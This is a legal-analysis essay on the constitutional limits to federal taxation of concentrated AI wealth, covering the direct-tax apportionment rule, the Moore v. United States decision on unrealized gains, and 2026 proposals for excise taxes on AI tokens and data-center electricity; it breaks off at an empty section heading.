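# Constitutional limits on taxing concentrated AI wealth in the United States

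## The rules for federal taxes and the kind of wealth AI has created

The Constitution gives Congress a broad power to tax but sets different rules for different kinds of tax. Congress may tax incomes, and it may tax activities if it does so uniformly across the country. If it taxes property itself, it may have to divide the bill among the states by population, which is so awkward that Congress has not tried it since the Civil War. A tax's category can therefore determine whether courts uphold it.

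These rules matter for artificial intelligence because the boom has so far made thousands of people rich mostly through shares that have risen in value and that they still hold. Tax lawyers call such a rise an unrealized gain. The federal income tax generally applies only when a gain is realized, meaning that the law treats it as received, usually because of a sale or a payment. Most proposals to tax AI fortunes would collect tax earlier, or from someone other than the shareholder, and each must fit into constitutional categories that date mostly from 1787.

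### The three clauses

Article I, Section 8 gives Congress the general power to tax, on the condition that "all duties, imposts and excises shall be uniform throughout the United States". An excise is a tax on an activity, transaction, use or privilege, such as the sale of gasoline. Duties and imposts are mostly charges on imports. The uniformity required is geographic, so an excise must apply in the same way wherever in the country its subject is found. Congress could not tax the same carriage at $8 in Virginia and $5 in Massachusetts, but it could tax a grand carriage more than a plain one.

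The second rule, which appears in sections 2 and 9 of Article I, covers any "capitation, or other direct, tax". A capitation is a fixed tax per person. Congress must apportion a direct tax, meaning that it must divide the total among the states by population. According to Kraynak's (2025) *Moore v. United States*, a comment on the Supreme Court's most recent major tax case, a state with twice the population of another must supply twice the money. The wealth of each state makes no difference.

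The third text is the Sixteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1913. It allows Congress to collect "taxes on incomes, from whatever source derived" without apportionment.

The Constitution does not define "direct" taxes, though head taxes and land taxes certainly count. When Rufus King, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, asked for the term's precise meaning, James Madison wrote in his notes that "no one answered". Justia's *Taxes*, an annotated text of the clause, reproduces the passage. Scholars still disagree about the purpose of apportionment. The Heritage Foundation's *Direct Taxes* presents it as a deliberate restraint by Framers who feared federal abuse, while Glogower's *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power* (2024) calls it an ambiguous by-product of the bargain over how far enslaved people would count toward seats in the House of Representatives.

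### Where the Court drew the line before 2024

The first test of the apportionment rule was a 1794 federal tax on carriages used to carry people. Daniel Hylton, who kept 125 chariots for his own use according to the agreed facts, argued that this was a direct tax and that Congress had failed to apportion it. In *Hylton v. United States* (1796) the justices upheld the tax, each giving his own reasons. The University of Chicago Press reprints their opinions under *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 4*.

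Justice Samuel Chase gave the example of a carriage tax that must raise $8,000 from each of two states with equal populations. (The printed report has $80,000, but his other numbers work only with the smaller sum.) If one state has 1,000 carriages and the other has 100, the tax is $8 per carriage in the first state and $80 in the second. Chase concluded that the Framers could have meant "direct taxes" to include only taxes that Congress could reasonably apportion. He was inclined to think that there were just two, the capitation and the tax on land, though he said that this was not a judicial opinion. He also doubted that a general assessment of personal property would be a direct tax. Personal property is roughly everything other than land and buildings, so it includes company shares.

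Justice William Paterson explained apportionment as a protection for the southern states, which had many slaves and large tracts of thinly settled land, and which feared that Congress would tax both at will. He called the rule "radically wrong" and refused to extend it by interpretation. Yet he allowed that if Congress taxed "in the aggregate or mass" the things found in every state, apportionment might be the proper method. The case did not require him to settle that question, and he left it open. His remark is the closest the early justices came to discussing a modern tax on net worth.

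For about a century, the Court kept to the narrow view of direct taxes. According to Glogower, whenever Congress introduced a new tax that apportionment would have made unworkable, the justices declined to call it direct.

*Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895) broke with that practice. The year before, Congress had enacted a 2 percent tax on incomes above $4,000. The Court first held that a tax on rent from land is in substance a tax on the land, and therefore direct. On rehearing, it held by five votes to four that, by the same logic, a tax on income from personal property, such as dividends and interest, is also direct. The majority did not think a tax on wages or business earnings was direct, but it struck down the whole income tax because it concluded that Congress could not have intended to leave the burden on people who worked for a living.

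The Sixteenth Amendment overturned the result in *Pollock* by allowing Congress to tax income, including dividends, interest and rent, without apportioning the tax. It does not mention taxes on property itself. Glogower argues that later decisions also rejected *Pollock*'s reasoning, since the Court no longer treats a tax on the income from property as a tax on the property, and that the case has little or no force left. That is a fair account of the part of the decision about income, but the part about personal property is harder to dismiss because of what the Court wrote in 2012.

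*NFIB v. Sebelius* concerned the Affordable Care Act, which required most people without health insurance to make a payment to the government. Chief Justice John Roberts upheld the payment as a tax, so he had to explain why it was not an unapportioned direct tax. He wrote that it was not a capitation because it did not fall on everyone regardless of circumstances. The amount depended on whether a person had insurance. The National Constitution Center traces the circumstances test to Chase's opinion in *Hylton*. Roberts also concluded that the payment was not a tax on the ownership of land or personal property. In doing so, he recounted that *Pollock* had added taxes on personal property to the list of direct taxes and that the Court continued to treat them as direct after 1913.

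The passage is a few paragraphs long, and the sentence about personal property did not affect the outcome, since nobody thought that going without insurance was a form of property. Courts are not bound by such remarks. But a lawyer challenging a tax on shareholdings can quote the sentence, and the lawyer defending the tax then has to argue that it shouldn't decide the case. Much of the argument over a federal wealth tax begins with this dispute.

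### What apportionment would do to a tax on wealth

Chase's carriage example also works with modern sums. Suppose two states each have 10 million people, but residents of the first own $1,000 billion of taxable wealth and residents of the second own $10 billion. If Congress apportions a $2 billion wealth tax between them by population, each state owes $1 billion. That is 0.1 percent of the wealth in the first state and 10 percent of the wealth in the second.

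The rate of an apportioned tax in any state equals the national tax per resident divided by that state's taxable wealth per resident, so poorer states face higher rates. Here the tax is $100 per resident, and taxable wealth per resident is $100,000 in one state and $1,000 in the other, which gives the same rates of 0.1 percent and 10 percent. A uniform tax would raise the $2 billion at just under 0.2 percent in both states, with about $1.98 billion coming from the rich state and $20 million from the poor one.

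A high threshold makes apportionment harder still, because only the wealth of the very rich is then taxable. A state where nobody crossed the threshold would still owe its full share, but no one there would be liable for it. So when a court classes a tax on large fortunes as direct, it effectively ends the tax.

### Who holds the gains, and where they live

AI wealth is easiest to see at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, which first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. According to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the day's closing price of $97.17 valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Those figures imply about 18 billion shares in all, so the offering covered little more than 5 percent of the company, and earlier holders kept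 nearly all the rest.

Much of the rest belongs to employees. Using Anthropic's registration filings, Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that employees held around 1.8 billion stock options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average. They also held other equity awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. Together, the options and awards were worth over $270 billion at the close of the first day of trading. Employees will owe income tax on a good part of this before any sale, because the law generally treats such awards as pay once a worker exercises the option or the shares vest.

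Founders who have owned stock since a company's early days, by contrast, usually owe no tax on its gains until they sell. In September 2026 Forbes estimated the fortunes of six Anthropic founders at about $15.5 billion each, and after the listing Cameron estimated that every founder was worth more than $20 billion. A founder who sold nothing in between would owe no income tax on the increase.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had not listed its shares by then. The business site 虎嗅网 relayed Forbes's September estimate that the company's president, Greg Brockman, was worth $25.5 billion, nearly all of it from a stake of just under 3 percent in OpenAI (*OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50*, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, held no direct stake and missed the list of the 400 richest Americans. The estimate of Brockman's wealth uses the $852 billion at which investors valued the company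 in March. By September, investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion, which would make his stake worth about $35 billion. The choice of valuation would change the amount subject to a tax on gains or holdings by billions of dollars, and there is no public share price to settle it.

The largest fortunes with a share in AI are older and more mixed. Forbes's ranking for December 1, 2026, as reported in InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), listed Elon Musk at $890 billion, chiefly in Tesla and in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google had $244 billion and $225 billion. Nobody can say precisely how much of this is AI wealth, because Musk's holdings include car factories and rockets, and Google was already very valuable before chatbots. Forbes (2026) did, however, credit an "AI-powered stock market boom" for the past year's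 rise in billionaires' fortunes. The gains can also reverse. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $44 billion in a month when its shares fell by a quarter.

The 400 richest Americans were worth a combined $8 trillion in 2026, up $1.4 trillion in a year (InnovationMap, 2026). American billionaires are concentrated in a few states. *Where America's ultra-wealthy live in 2025* (lovemoney, 2025) lists 194 in California, 137 in New York, 116 in Florida and 81 in Texas, about 61 percent of the 868 nationwide. Roughly a third of Americans live in those four states (VoiceTube, 2024). Ohio, with nearly 12 million people, had seven billionaires. If Congress had apportioned a tax on billionaires among the states by population that year, the average billionaire in Ohio would have owed more than eight times as much as the average one in California.

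The number of billionaires in each state understates the problem, since fortunes differ so much in size. The Center Square's *A record 989 billionaires are in the U.S., 88 are in Texas* (2026) lists Musk and the computer maker Michael Dell as the two richest Texans, and on the December figures they together held more than $1 trillion. If Musk moved to Ohio, an apportioned tax on billionaires would drop sharply for the other billionaires there and jump for those still in Texas. AI stock is probably more concentrated in California than billionaire wealth in general, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco.

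### What every proposal has to settle

Taxing the companies' profits would avoid the problem of unsold shares, but the leading AI developers had little or no profit to tax. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax for this reason. Proposals therefore take several approaches, which can be compared by asking the same questions of each, using one Anthropic founder's $20 billion of stock as the example.

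Congress could tax the founder for owning the shares, for the rise in their price, or for selling them. It could instead tax the computing that Anthropic does. A tax on ownership would most resemble a direct tax, while a tax on computing would most resemble an excise. A tax on the rise in price would fall somewhere between the two, for reasons that depend on the meaning of "incomes" in the Sixteenth Amendment.

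The Sixteenth Amendment clearly covers a tax on gains when shares are sold, but it might not cover a yearly tax on the change in the share price, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether the amendment extends to gains the owner has not yet realized.

Congress can tax the company or its shareholders, and it sometimes taxes shareholders on income that only their company has received, a method known as attribution.

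Almost all taxes are payable in money. A founder with $20 billion in stock may have little cash, and one current proposal would have AI companies pay with their own shares. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so a tax paid in shares is open to the objection that it is a taking without compensation. That objection is seldom raised against taxes paid in dollars.

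## Moore v. United States and the open question of unrealized gains

In 2023 Charles and Kathleen Moore, a couple in Washington State seeking a refund of $14,729 in tax, brought the meaning of "incomes" in the Sixteenth Amendment before the Supreme Court. According to *The Moores Lost Their Claim and Moore* (Batchelder, Glogower and colleagues, 2024), the couple and their supporters also hoped to limit Congress's power to tax wealth and unsold gains in future. In June 2024 the Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two, but it did not decide whether Congress may tax unrealized gains.

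### The Moores and KisanKraft

In 2006 Ravindra Kumar Agrawal, a friend and former coworker of Charles Moore, founded KisanKraft, a Bangalore company that supplies affordable equipment to small farmers in India. The Moores invested $40,000 and held about 13 percent. Agrawal and his wife owned about 80 percent, ran the business and reinvested all its profits. By 2017 the company had more than 300 employees. The Moores received financial statements every year but never a dividend, and they had no power to demand one. Judge Patrick Bumatay tells this history in his dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Charles Moore v. USA* (2022).

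Before 2017, American shareholders generally owed no US tax on a foreign company's business profits until the company paid them out. The main exception was subpart F, which Congress enacted in 1962. Under these rules, Americans who own at least 10 percent of an American-controlled foreign company owe tax each year on their share of certain kinds of its income, mostly passive income such as interest, even if the company pays them nothing. The rules did not cover ordinary business profits, so companies had a reason to leave those profits abroad. By 2015 they had accumulated an estimated $2.6 trillion there.

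The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 ended most US taxes on American corporations' foreign profits. It also imposed a one-time Mandatory Repatriation Tax on the profits that American-controlled foreign companies had built up since 1986. Congress wrote the tax into subpart F, so it fell on the American shareholders subpart F already covered, those who owned at least 10 percent of such a company. They owed 15.5 percent on earnings held in cash and 8 percent on the rest. The government expected to collect $340 billion.

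The Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states, put the Moores' retained earnings at $508,000 and their additional taxable income at $132,512. The $508,000 must be the couple's own share, because a 13 percent share of a $508,000 total would be well below the income taxed. Their bill was just under 3 percent of the profits the law attributed to them.

The Moores paid the tax and sued for a refund. They argued that they had received no income, so the government had taxed them for owning shares. That would make the tax an unapportioned direct tax on property. They relied mainly on a century-old case about Standard Oil stock.

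### Macomber and the stock dividend

The dispute in the Supreme Court's *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920) began in January 1916, when the Standard Oil Company of California gave its shareholders one new share for every two they held. Myrtle Macomber, who had 2,200 shares, received 1,100 more. The issue raised the company's total from about 500,000 shares to 750,000, so her stake stayed at 0.44 percent. Congress had declared that such stock dividends were income, and the tax collector taxed her on $19,877, the face value of the new shares that represented profits earned since March 1913.

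Justice Mahlon Pitney, writing for a divided Court, defined income as a gain "derived from capital, from labor, or from both combined" and stressed the word "derived". In his view, growth in the value of an investment became income only when it was "severed from the capital" and the taxpayer received it for separate use. Macomber had received nothing from the company's assets, so the tax fell on her capital and Congress would have had to apportion it. By this definition, an Anthropic founder whose shares gain $5 billion in a year has no income from the gain until she sells some of them.

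The government had also argued that a shareholder's part of a company's undistributed profits was her income even before the company issued any new shares. Pitney rejected this as well, writing that the stockholder's share in accumulated profits "is capital, not income". A century later the Moores relied on that remark because it described their position as KisanKraft shareholders.

Later justices gradually narrowed Pitney's definition. In *Helvering v. Bruun* (1940), the Supreme Court considered the case of a landowner who had leased out a lot for 99 years. The tenant replaced the building on it, then lost the lease after falling behind on rent and taxes. The owner got the land back with a new building that had added $51,434.25 to its value, after an allowance for the old one. He argued that he had no income until he sold, since nobody could sever the building from the land. Justice Owen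 Roberts replied that Pitney's phrases had served to distinguish a stock dividend from an ordinary one and did not control other cases. He wrote that a taxpayer could realize a gain through an exchange of property, relief from a debt or some other completed transaction.

In *Helvering v. Horst* (1940), a father detached interest coupons from his bonds and gave them to his son, who collected the money. The Supreme Court held that the father owed tax on it, and described the rule that income is not taxable until realized as "founded on administrative convenience". If the rule is only a convenience, Congress can presumably drop it. In *Helvering v. Griffiths* (1943), the Court wrote that *Horst* had "undermined" the theory behind *Macomber*.

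In *Commissioner v. Glenshaw Glass* (1955), the Court held that punitive damages were taxable income, even though they come from neither capital nor labor in any ordinary sense. It explained that Pitney's definition was never meant as a test for every later question about income. But it described the damages as gains "clearly realized", over which the taxpayers had complete control.

In each of these cases something had happened besides a rise in price. The landlord had regained his lot with a new building on it, the son had cashed the coupons, and the companies had collected their damages. The decisions weakened Pitney's definition, but none involved a tax on an asset that had only risen in value, so two groups of Ninth Circuit judges could read them in opposite ways.

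The three judges who heard the Moores' appeal in June 2022 concluded that "realization of income is not a constitutional requirement". They relied on *Horst* and *Griffiths* and pointed out that Pitney had written only that income "may be defined" as he proposed. They also noted that KisanKraft had undoubtedly earned income, which would have been enough to uphold the tax.

In November 2022 the full court declined to rehear the case, and Bumatay dissented with three colleagues. He wrote that no other court in the country had ever held that an income tax doesn't require realized income. He argued that the justices in *Horst* had assumed income must be realized, because they asked whether the father's gift amounted to a realization. He cited dictionaries from around 1913 and a treatise published that year by Henry Campbell Black, the compiler of *Black's Law Dictionary*. Black wrote that when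 a bond bought at a discount reaches full price, its owner can make a profit by selling but has not made one yet. Bumatay feared that without a realization requirement, Congress could avoid apportionment by calling almost any property tax an income tax.

Bumatay has the better reading of what *Horst* decided. But "administrative convenience" is an odd way to describe a constitutional command, and the remark in *Griffiths* is hard to reconcile with his view that the rule survived intact.

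### How the Supreme Court upheld the tax

The Court had agreed to decide whether Congress may tax "unrealized sums" without apportionment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization”* (2024), Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, instead decided whether Congress may attribute a company's realized but undistributed income to its shareholders and then tax them on their portions.

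Kavanaugh first explained that taxes on income, including income from property, are indirect taxes that need no apportionment. He wrote that this had been the general understanding before *Pollock* and that the Sixteenth Amendment had confirmed it. He then reasoned that KisanKraft had realized income by selling equipment at a profit, so the tax was on realized income, regardless of who had to pay it.

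The remaining question was attribution. Congress has long taxed partners on their partnership's profits, whether or not the partnership pays them out. It does the same with the owners of S corporations, which are companies that choose to have their shareholders taxed in their place, and with shareholders under subpart F. Courts had repeatedly upheld such taxes. In a 1938 partnership case, for example, the Supreme Court treated it as irrelevant whether a partner could draw his share of the income.

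Kavanaugh reasoned that *Macomber* did not bar the tax because Congress had not attributed Standard Oil's income to anyone in that case. It had taxed the new shares themselves, and neither the company nor its shareholders realized income when the company issued them. Pitney's line about accumulated profits was therefore dictum, a remark unnecessary to the decision that does not bind later courts.

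The Moores accepted that the taxes on partners, S corporation owners and subpart F shareholders were valid, so they had to show that the repatriation tax was different. They proposed a test called constructive realization, which treats shareholders as having received income if they have enough control over it. But, as Kraynak explains, both subpart F and the repatriation tax apply to anyone with a 10 percent stake, so shareholders have the same degree of control under each. Kavanaugh dismissed the couple's distinctions as ad hoc.

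Kavanaugh also wrote that the Moores' theory could invalidate "vast swaths" of the tax code, and he listed provisions at risk. Some involve no attribution, such as the rules that tax certain bondholders on interest before they receive it and the annual tax on certain futures contracts. He reasoned that losing all this revenue would force Congress to cut programs or raise other taxes, and concluded that the Constitution "does not require that fiscal calamity".

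The holding covers only taxing an entity's shareholders on income that the entity has realized but not distributed, when Congress has attributed that income to the shareholders and has not taxed the entity on it. The last condition matters for American corporations, which normally pay their own income tax. As Fortune (2024) reported, Kavanaugh wrote that "nothing in this opinion should be read to authorize" taxing a company and its owners on the same undistributed income. The majority also left open whether Congress may tax holdings, wealth, net worth or appreciation, meaning a rise in an asset's value.

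Most AI fortunes consist of unrealized gains, and the majority left open whether Congress can tax such gains as income. KisanKraft had 11 years of profits, which Congress could attribute to its shareholders. A developer that makes no profit has no income to attribute, and its share price rises because investors expect it to earn money later. A yearly tax on that rise would therefore depend on how the Court answers the open question.

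### Where the nine justices stand

Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kavanaugh's opinion. Of the four, only Jackson went further, writing a separate concurrence that disputed the claim that the Sixteenth Amendment requires realization. Kraynak reads her as concluding that it does not. She added that even if the repatriation tax was not an income tax, it might be a valid excise on the privilege of doing business through a foreign company. She thought voters, not judges, should usually correct an unpopular tax.

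Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed only that the Moores should lose. She read "derived" in the amendment as a synonym for "realized". To realize income, she wrote, a person must "receive something new and valuable beyond the property she already owns". The building in *Bruun* meets that test, but a higher share price seems not to, because the founder still owns the same shares.

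Barrett found that the Moores had realized nothing. She also thought the majority had been "too quick to bless" attribution, whose validity in her view depends on the relationship between the shareholder and the income, including how much power the shareholder has over it. She voted to uphold the tax because the couple had conceded that subpart F was constitutional and she could see no meaningful difference between subpart F and the tax. A future taxpayer who refuses to make that concession might therefore win her vote.

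Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would have struck the tax down. He argued that the Sixteenth Amendment separates "incomes" from the "source" that produces them, and that a realization requirement keeps the two apart. He called the majority's attribution doctrine "an unsupported invention". He wrote that the older cases at most let Congress attribute income to owners to defeat tax evasion.

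Four justices hold that an unapportioned income tax requires realization, one rejects that view, and four have not taken a position. If the same nine justices heard a challenge to a tax on unrealized gains and divided on this point alone, the challenger would need one vote from Roberts, Kavanaugh, Sotomayor or Kagan, and the government would need all four. In 2012, Roberts listed taxes on personal property among direct taxes, which gives challengers some hope, though he was not discussing gains.

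The Court's membership had not changed by early November 2026. *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* (Stanton, 2026) reported after the midterm elections that President Trump had appointed no justice in his second term. Alito had said in August that he would stay for another term, according to *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (ABC News, 2026). Democrats will hold at least 54 Senate seats from January 2027, enough to block a nominee.

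The political scientist Paul Collins told Stanton that Alito and Thomas, who both favor a realization requirement, were the justices most likely to retire. If one of them left and the Senate did not fill the seat, the remaining eight could split evenly, which would leave the lower court's ruling in place. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, is in the Ninth Circuit, whose 2022 opinion in Moore favored the government. The Supreme Court affirmed the result without approving or rejecting the opinion's reasoning on realization, so the opinion's weight in a new case is uncertain.

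### Who gained from the decision

Soon after losing, the Moores' side described the outcome as a partial win. In *Moore Attorney*, a July 2024 interview with Shaw, their lawyer Jeffrey Paravano said the opinion "in a way validated our arguments". He noted that Kavanaugh had written that "income requires realization" and that only Jackson had denied it. He argued that lower courts must follow *Macomber*, so he did not expect the government to win later cases by claiming that realization is optional. He also concluded that a wealth tax would be a direct tax on property. The Heritage Foundation's *After Moore v. U.S., Wealth Taxes Are Only Mostly Dead* likewise found rules in the opinion that would undermine such taxes, and quoted Kavanaugh's statement that a tax on net worth "might be considered a tax on property, not income".

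Both quotations are weaker in context. The first comes from Kavanaugh's summary of what the Court stated in *Macomber* in 1920. As Batchelder and colleagues point out, he added in a footnote that he was not addressing whether a gain must be realized to count as income. In the same footnote, he left open whether Pitney's discussion of realization was itself a dictum, which gives lower courts more freedom than Paravano allows. They must follow *Macomber* on ordinary stock dividends, but how far it binds them in other cases is disputed.

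Kavanaugh's remark about net worth also reports someone else's position. In the passage, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he attributes it to the government's brief and oral argument. The remark is more useful to challengers because it shows that the government's own lawyers distinguished a tax on wealth from a tax on income, but it does not show that five justices agreed with them.

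Batchelder and colleagues, several of whom had filed a brief supporting the government, think the logic of *Moore* favors Congress. They emphasize the Court's list of endangered tax provisions, which includes rules that tax bond interest before anyone pays it. If the justices would protect those rules, they might also protect other taxes that come due before a sale. Kraynak also noticed that attribution cannot explain why the bond rules are valid, because there is no company whose income Congress could attribute to the bondholder. He thinks the list was either rhetoric or a sign that *Macomber*'s realization requirement has loosened in general.

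Batchelder and colleagues also argue that even if the Sixteenth Amendment covers only realized income, Article I might let Congress tax unrealized income without apportionment. They rely on Kavanaugh's description of income taxes as indirect under the original Constitution. But this argument works only if a tax on an unsold gain is an income tax, or at least not a tax on the property itself, and the two sides disagree about that.

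Kraynak, writing in January 2025, was more critical of the Court. The majority considered whether anyone in the chain had realized income, whereas the test in *Macomber* was whether the taxpayer had. He found no support for this change in the amendment's text. He also thought it did not fit the practical reason for the realization rule, which is that the taxpayer and the tax office can easily notice a sale or exchange, because nothing about the Moores' investment had changed in 2017 except the law. He doubted that *Moore* helps a wealth tax much, since Kavanaugh relied on long practice and on the danger of suddenly removing existing taxes, and neither supports a tax that Congress has yet to enact.

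Scholarship from 2026 remains divided over *Moore*. Barnes-Gutierrez (2026), in *Asked and Unanswered*, argues that the Court wrongly treated undistributed profits, traditionally part of the shareholder's property, as income. Among other authorities, she cites *Ivan Allen Co. v. United States* (1975), in which the justices wrote that unrealized appreciation does not enter into a corporation's income. But that case interpreted the tax code, so it offers little guidance on what Congress could do by changing the code. Donald and Alex Tobin defend *Moore* as a pragmatic reading of the Constitution that avoided a calamity in the tax system, according to *Living Constitutionalism, Originalism, and the 16th Amendment*, TaxProf Blog's summary of their 2026 law review article.

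Within a week of the ruling, the Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers could avoid the dispute by taxing gains only when they are realized. For the largest AI fortunes, that would usually mean waiting until the founders sell.

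## Excise taxes on computing power, tokens and data centers

Congress could avoid the question that *Moore* left open by taxing what AI companies do instead of what their shareholders own. A tax on selling AI services or using electricity is an excise, so Congress would not have to apportion it or wait for anyone to realize a gain. Several members of Congress proposed such taxes in 2026. These taxes have a firmer constitutional basis than a tax on shares, but they would take very little from a founder's fortune.

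### The 2026 proposals

Language models read and write text as tokens, small units of data that are often parts of words. On August 6, 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, which would tax tokens. A company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay the higher amount. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that one calculation uses the value of the company's tokens and the other uses its revenue from AI services, plus certain dealings with affiliated companies. The rates would be 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and both would rise if unemployment went above that level.

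At those rates, the token calculation gives the higher figure only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue. That could happen at a company that includes AI in another product for free. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an online summary, describes the base as the market value of all tokens a company processes, which would include free ones. But a press release from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to tokens that companies sell.

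The tax would fall on large companies that develop AI models or sell access to them. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company that deploys the model would pay if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. The revenue would fund a new Work Protection Administration to create jobs in fields such as housing and child care. The idea has some support in the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models and admitted that it was against his economic interest.

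In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts instead proposed an excise on the energy that data centers use, as Roll Call reported in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). In August Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon put a similar idea into a bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), which would charge 1 cent for each kilowatt-hour that a data center uses if its capacity or peak load exceeds 1 megawatt. The tax is not limited to AI, so a large center that only hosts websites would owe it too. The money would go in equal parts to five federal funds, including those for highways, affordable housing and cleaning up hazardous waste.

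Salinas's text imposes the tax "on each data center" and defines a data center as a facility, without specifying who must pay. A building can have an owner, an operator and several tenants, so Congress or the Treasury would have to choose among them. A proposal from Senator Ron Wyden's staff would tax data centers' gross receipts and require the operator to pay.

According to Techstrong IT, Virginia began taxing data centers' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on July 1, 2026, including power that the centers generate themselves. The state may keep up to $600 million a year and must refund any excess to operators.

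Taxes on chips and computing time are less developed. Ramzanali's 34 options include a tax on computer equipment, a tariff or export fee on AI chips and a tax on cloud computing. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare a token tax with a tax on FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that chips perform. They prefer the token tax because they think it poses less risk to innovation. Their token tax would apply only to sales to final consumers. At a 10 percent rate, a model provider that bills a consumer $1 for tokens would owe an extra 10 cents, while a business buying a chatbot to use in its own services would owe nothing.

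### Why a tax on an activity is an excise

In 1898, to help pay for the war with Spain, Congress taxed sales of goods at exchanges and boards of trade at 1 cent per $100. James Nicol sold two carloads of oats at the Chicago Board of Trade without making the stamped memorandum of sale that the law required. A court fined him and sent him to jail until he paid. He argued that a tax on the sale of oats, measured by their value, was a tax on the oats themselves, which Congress had failed to apportion.

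In *Nicol v. Ames* (1899), Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for the Supreme Court that the tax on Nicol's sale of oats fell on his use of the exchange, which gave a seller a ready market, a quick price and more certain payment. The value of the oats only measured how much he had used the exchange. Peckham also told courts to judge a tax by its "actual, practical results" and not by economists' theories. But he wrote that a tax on every sale, wherever made, would be "really and practically upon property".

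That remark left room for a challenge by George Thomas, a New York broker whom a court had fined $500 for selling railroad shares without tax stamps. The same 1898 law taxed sales of shares whether or not they took place on an exchange. Thomas's lawyers cited *Nicol* and argued that a tax on selling shares was a tax on the shares. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Thomas v. United States* (1904). Chief Justice Melville Fuller, who had written the *Pollock* opinions, wrote that the tax was "contingent on the happening of the event of sale" and so lacked "the element of absolute and unavoidable demand". He defined duties, imposts and excises broadly, to include charges on making, selling and consuming commodities, and on particular business transactions.

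After *Thomas*, Peckham's remark about sales carries little weight. The practical test is whether an owner could keep the property and owe nothing. A broker who kept his railroad shares owed no stamp tax. An Anthropic founder could likewise avoid a tax on selling shares by keeping them, but could avoid a tax on holding them only by giving them up.

The token and electricity proposals pass this test easily. A company that processes no tokens and sells no AI services would owe nothing under Casar's bill, nor would an idle data center under Salinas's. Salinas's text places the tax on the data center, which is property, so a challenger might object. The answer under *Nicol* is that the amount depends entirely on the electricity used.

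### Taxing a chip's sale, its use or its possession

Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and Congress wants to collect $1,500 in tax on it. Congress might tax the sale at 5 percent, tax each hour the chip runs at a rate that yields $1,500 in a typical year, or charge $1,500 a year to whoever owns the chip on January 1.

The tax on the sale is the safest, because it closely resembles the one in *Thomas*. If Congress collected it at the border, it would be a tariff, which is an impost and also needs no apportionment. But a sales tax would miss chips that companies already own and chips that a company designs and keeps for itself. Congress could reach the chips a company makes for itself with a tax on manufacture.

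The tax on use would probably survive as well. In *Billings v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on the use of foreign-built yachts. But when the Court upheld the gift tax in *Bromley v. McCaughn* (1929), it described a tax on a single power of ownership as an excise and left open whether a tax on every use of a piece of property would amount to a tax on the property. Because computing is the only real use of an AI chip, a cloud company could argue that a tax on every hour of computing is a tax on the chip. The government would answer that no tax is due on an idle chip, which seems the stronger argument, though a minimum charge for idle chips would weaken it.

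The tax on possession is the most vulnerable. It is due whether the chip is running or sitting in a warehouse, so it is unavoidable in a way that the tax in *Thomas* was not. It also fits Chief Justice Roberts's 2012 statement that taxes on personal property are direct. The government could reply that *Hylton* upheld a tax on keeping carriages, but in *Pollock* the Court read *Hylton* as deciding only that the carriage tax was an excise. Congress could try to fit within that reading by taxing companies for "keeping chips for use in an AI business." It is doubtful that this wording would be enough, because courts look at how a tax operates.

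### Data centers in a few states

Data centers cluster in a few places, especially northern Virginia, so a federal tax on their electricity would raise far more in Virginia than in most states. This would not violate the uniformity rule, because the rate would be the same everywhere. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld a tax of 50 cents on each immigrant arriving by ship, although most landed in New York.

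Whether Congress may define a tax by geography is a harder question. In 1980 it taxed windfall profits on crude oil but exempted oil from a defined area of Alaska, mostly north of the Arctic Circle. Oil producers in other states sued, and in *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983) a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the exemption. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a tax satisfies the uniformity rule if Congress defines its subject without reference to place. If Congress does refer to place, courts examine the law closely for actual discrimination between regions. The Alaskan exemption passed because Congress based it on neutral factors, such as the climate and the high cost of producing oil there.

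Salinas's bill does not refer to place, so it should pass without close examination. Congress could even set a higher rate where data centers strain the power grid, if it defined strain by a measure such as spare generating capacity and applied that measure everywhere. A higher rate for "data centers in Virginia" would need a justification as good as the Alaskan one.

Congress could also spare operators in Virginia from paying both taxes in full by giving them a credit for the state tax they have already paid. In *Florida v. Mellon* (1927) the Court upheld a similar credit in the federal estate tax, even though Florida had no inheritance tax and its residents could not benefit.

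### AI services sold abroad

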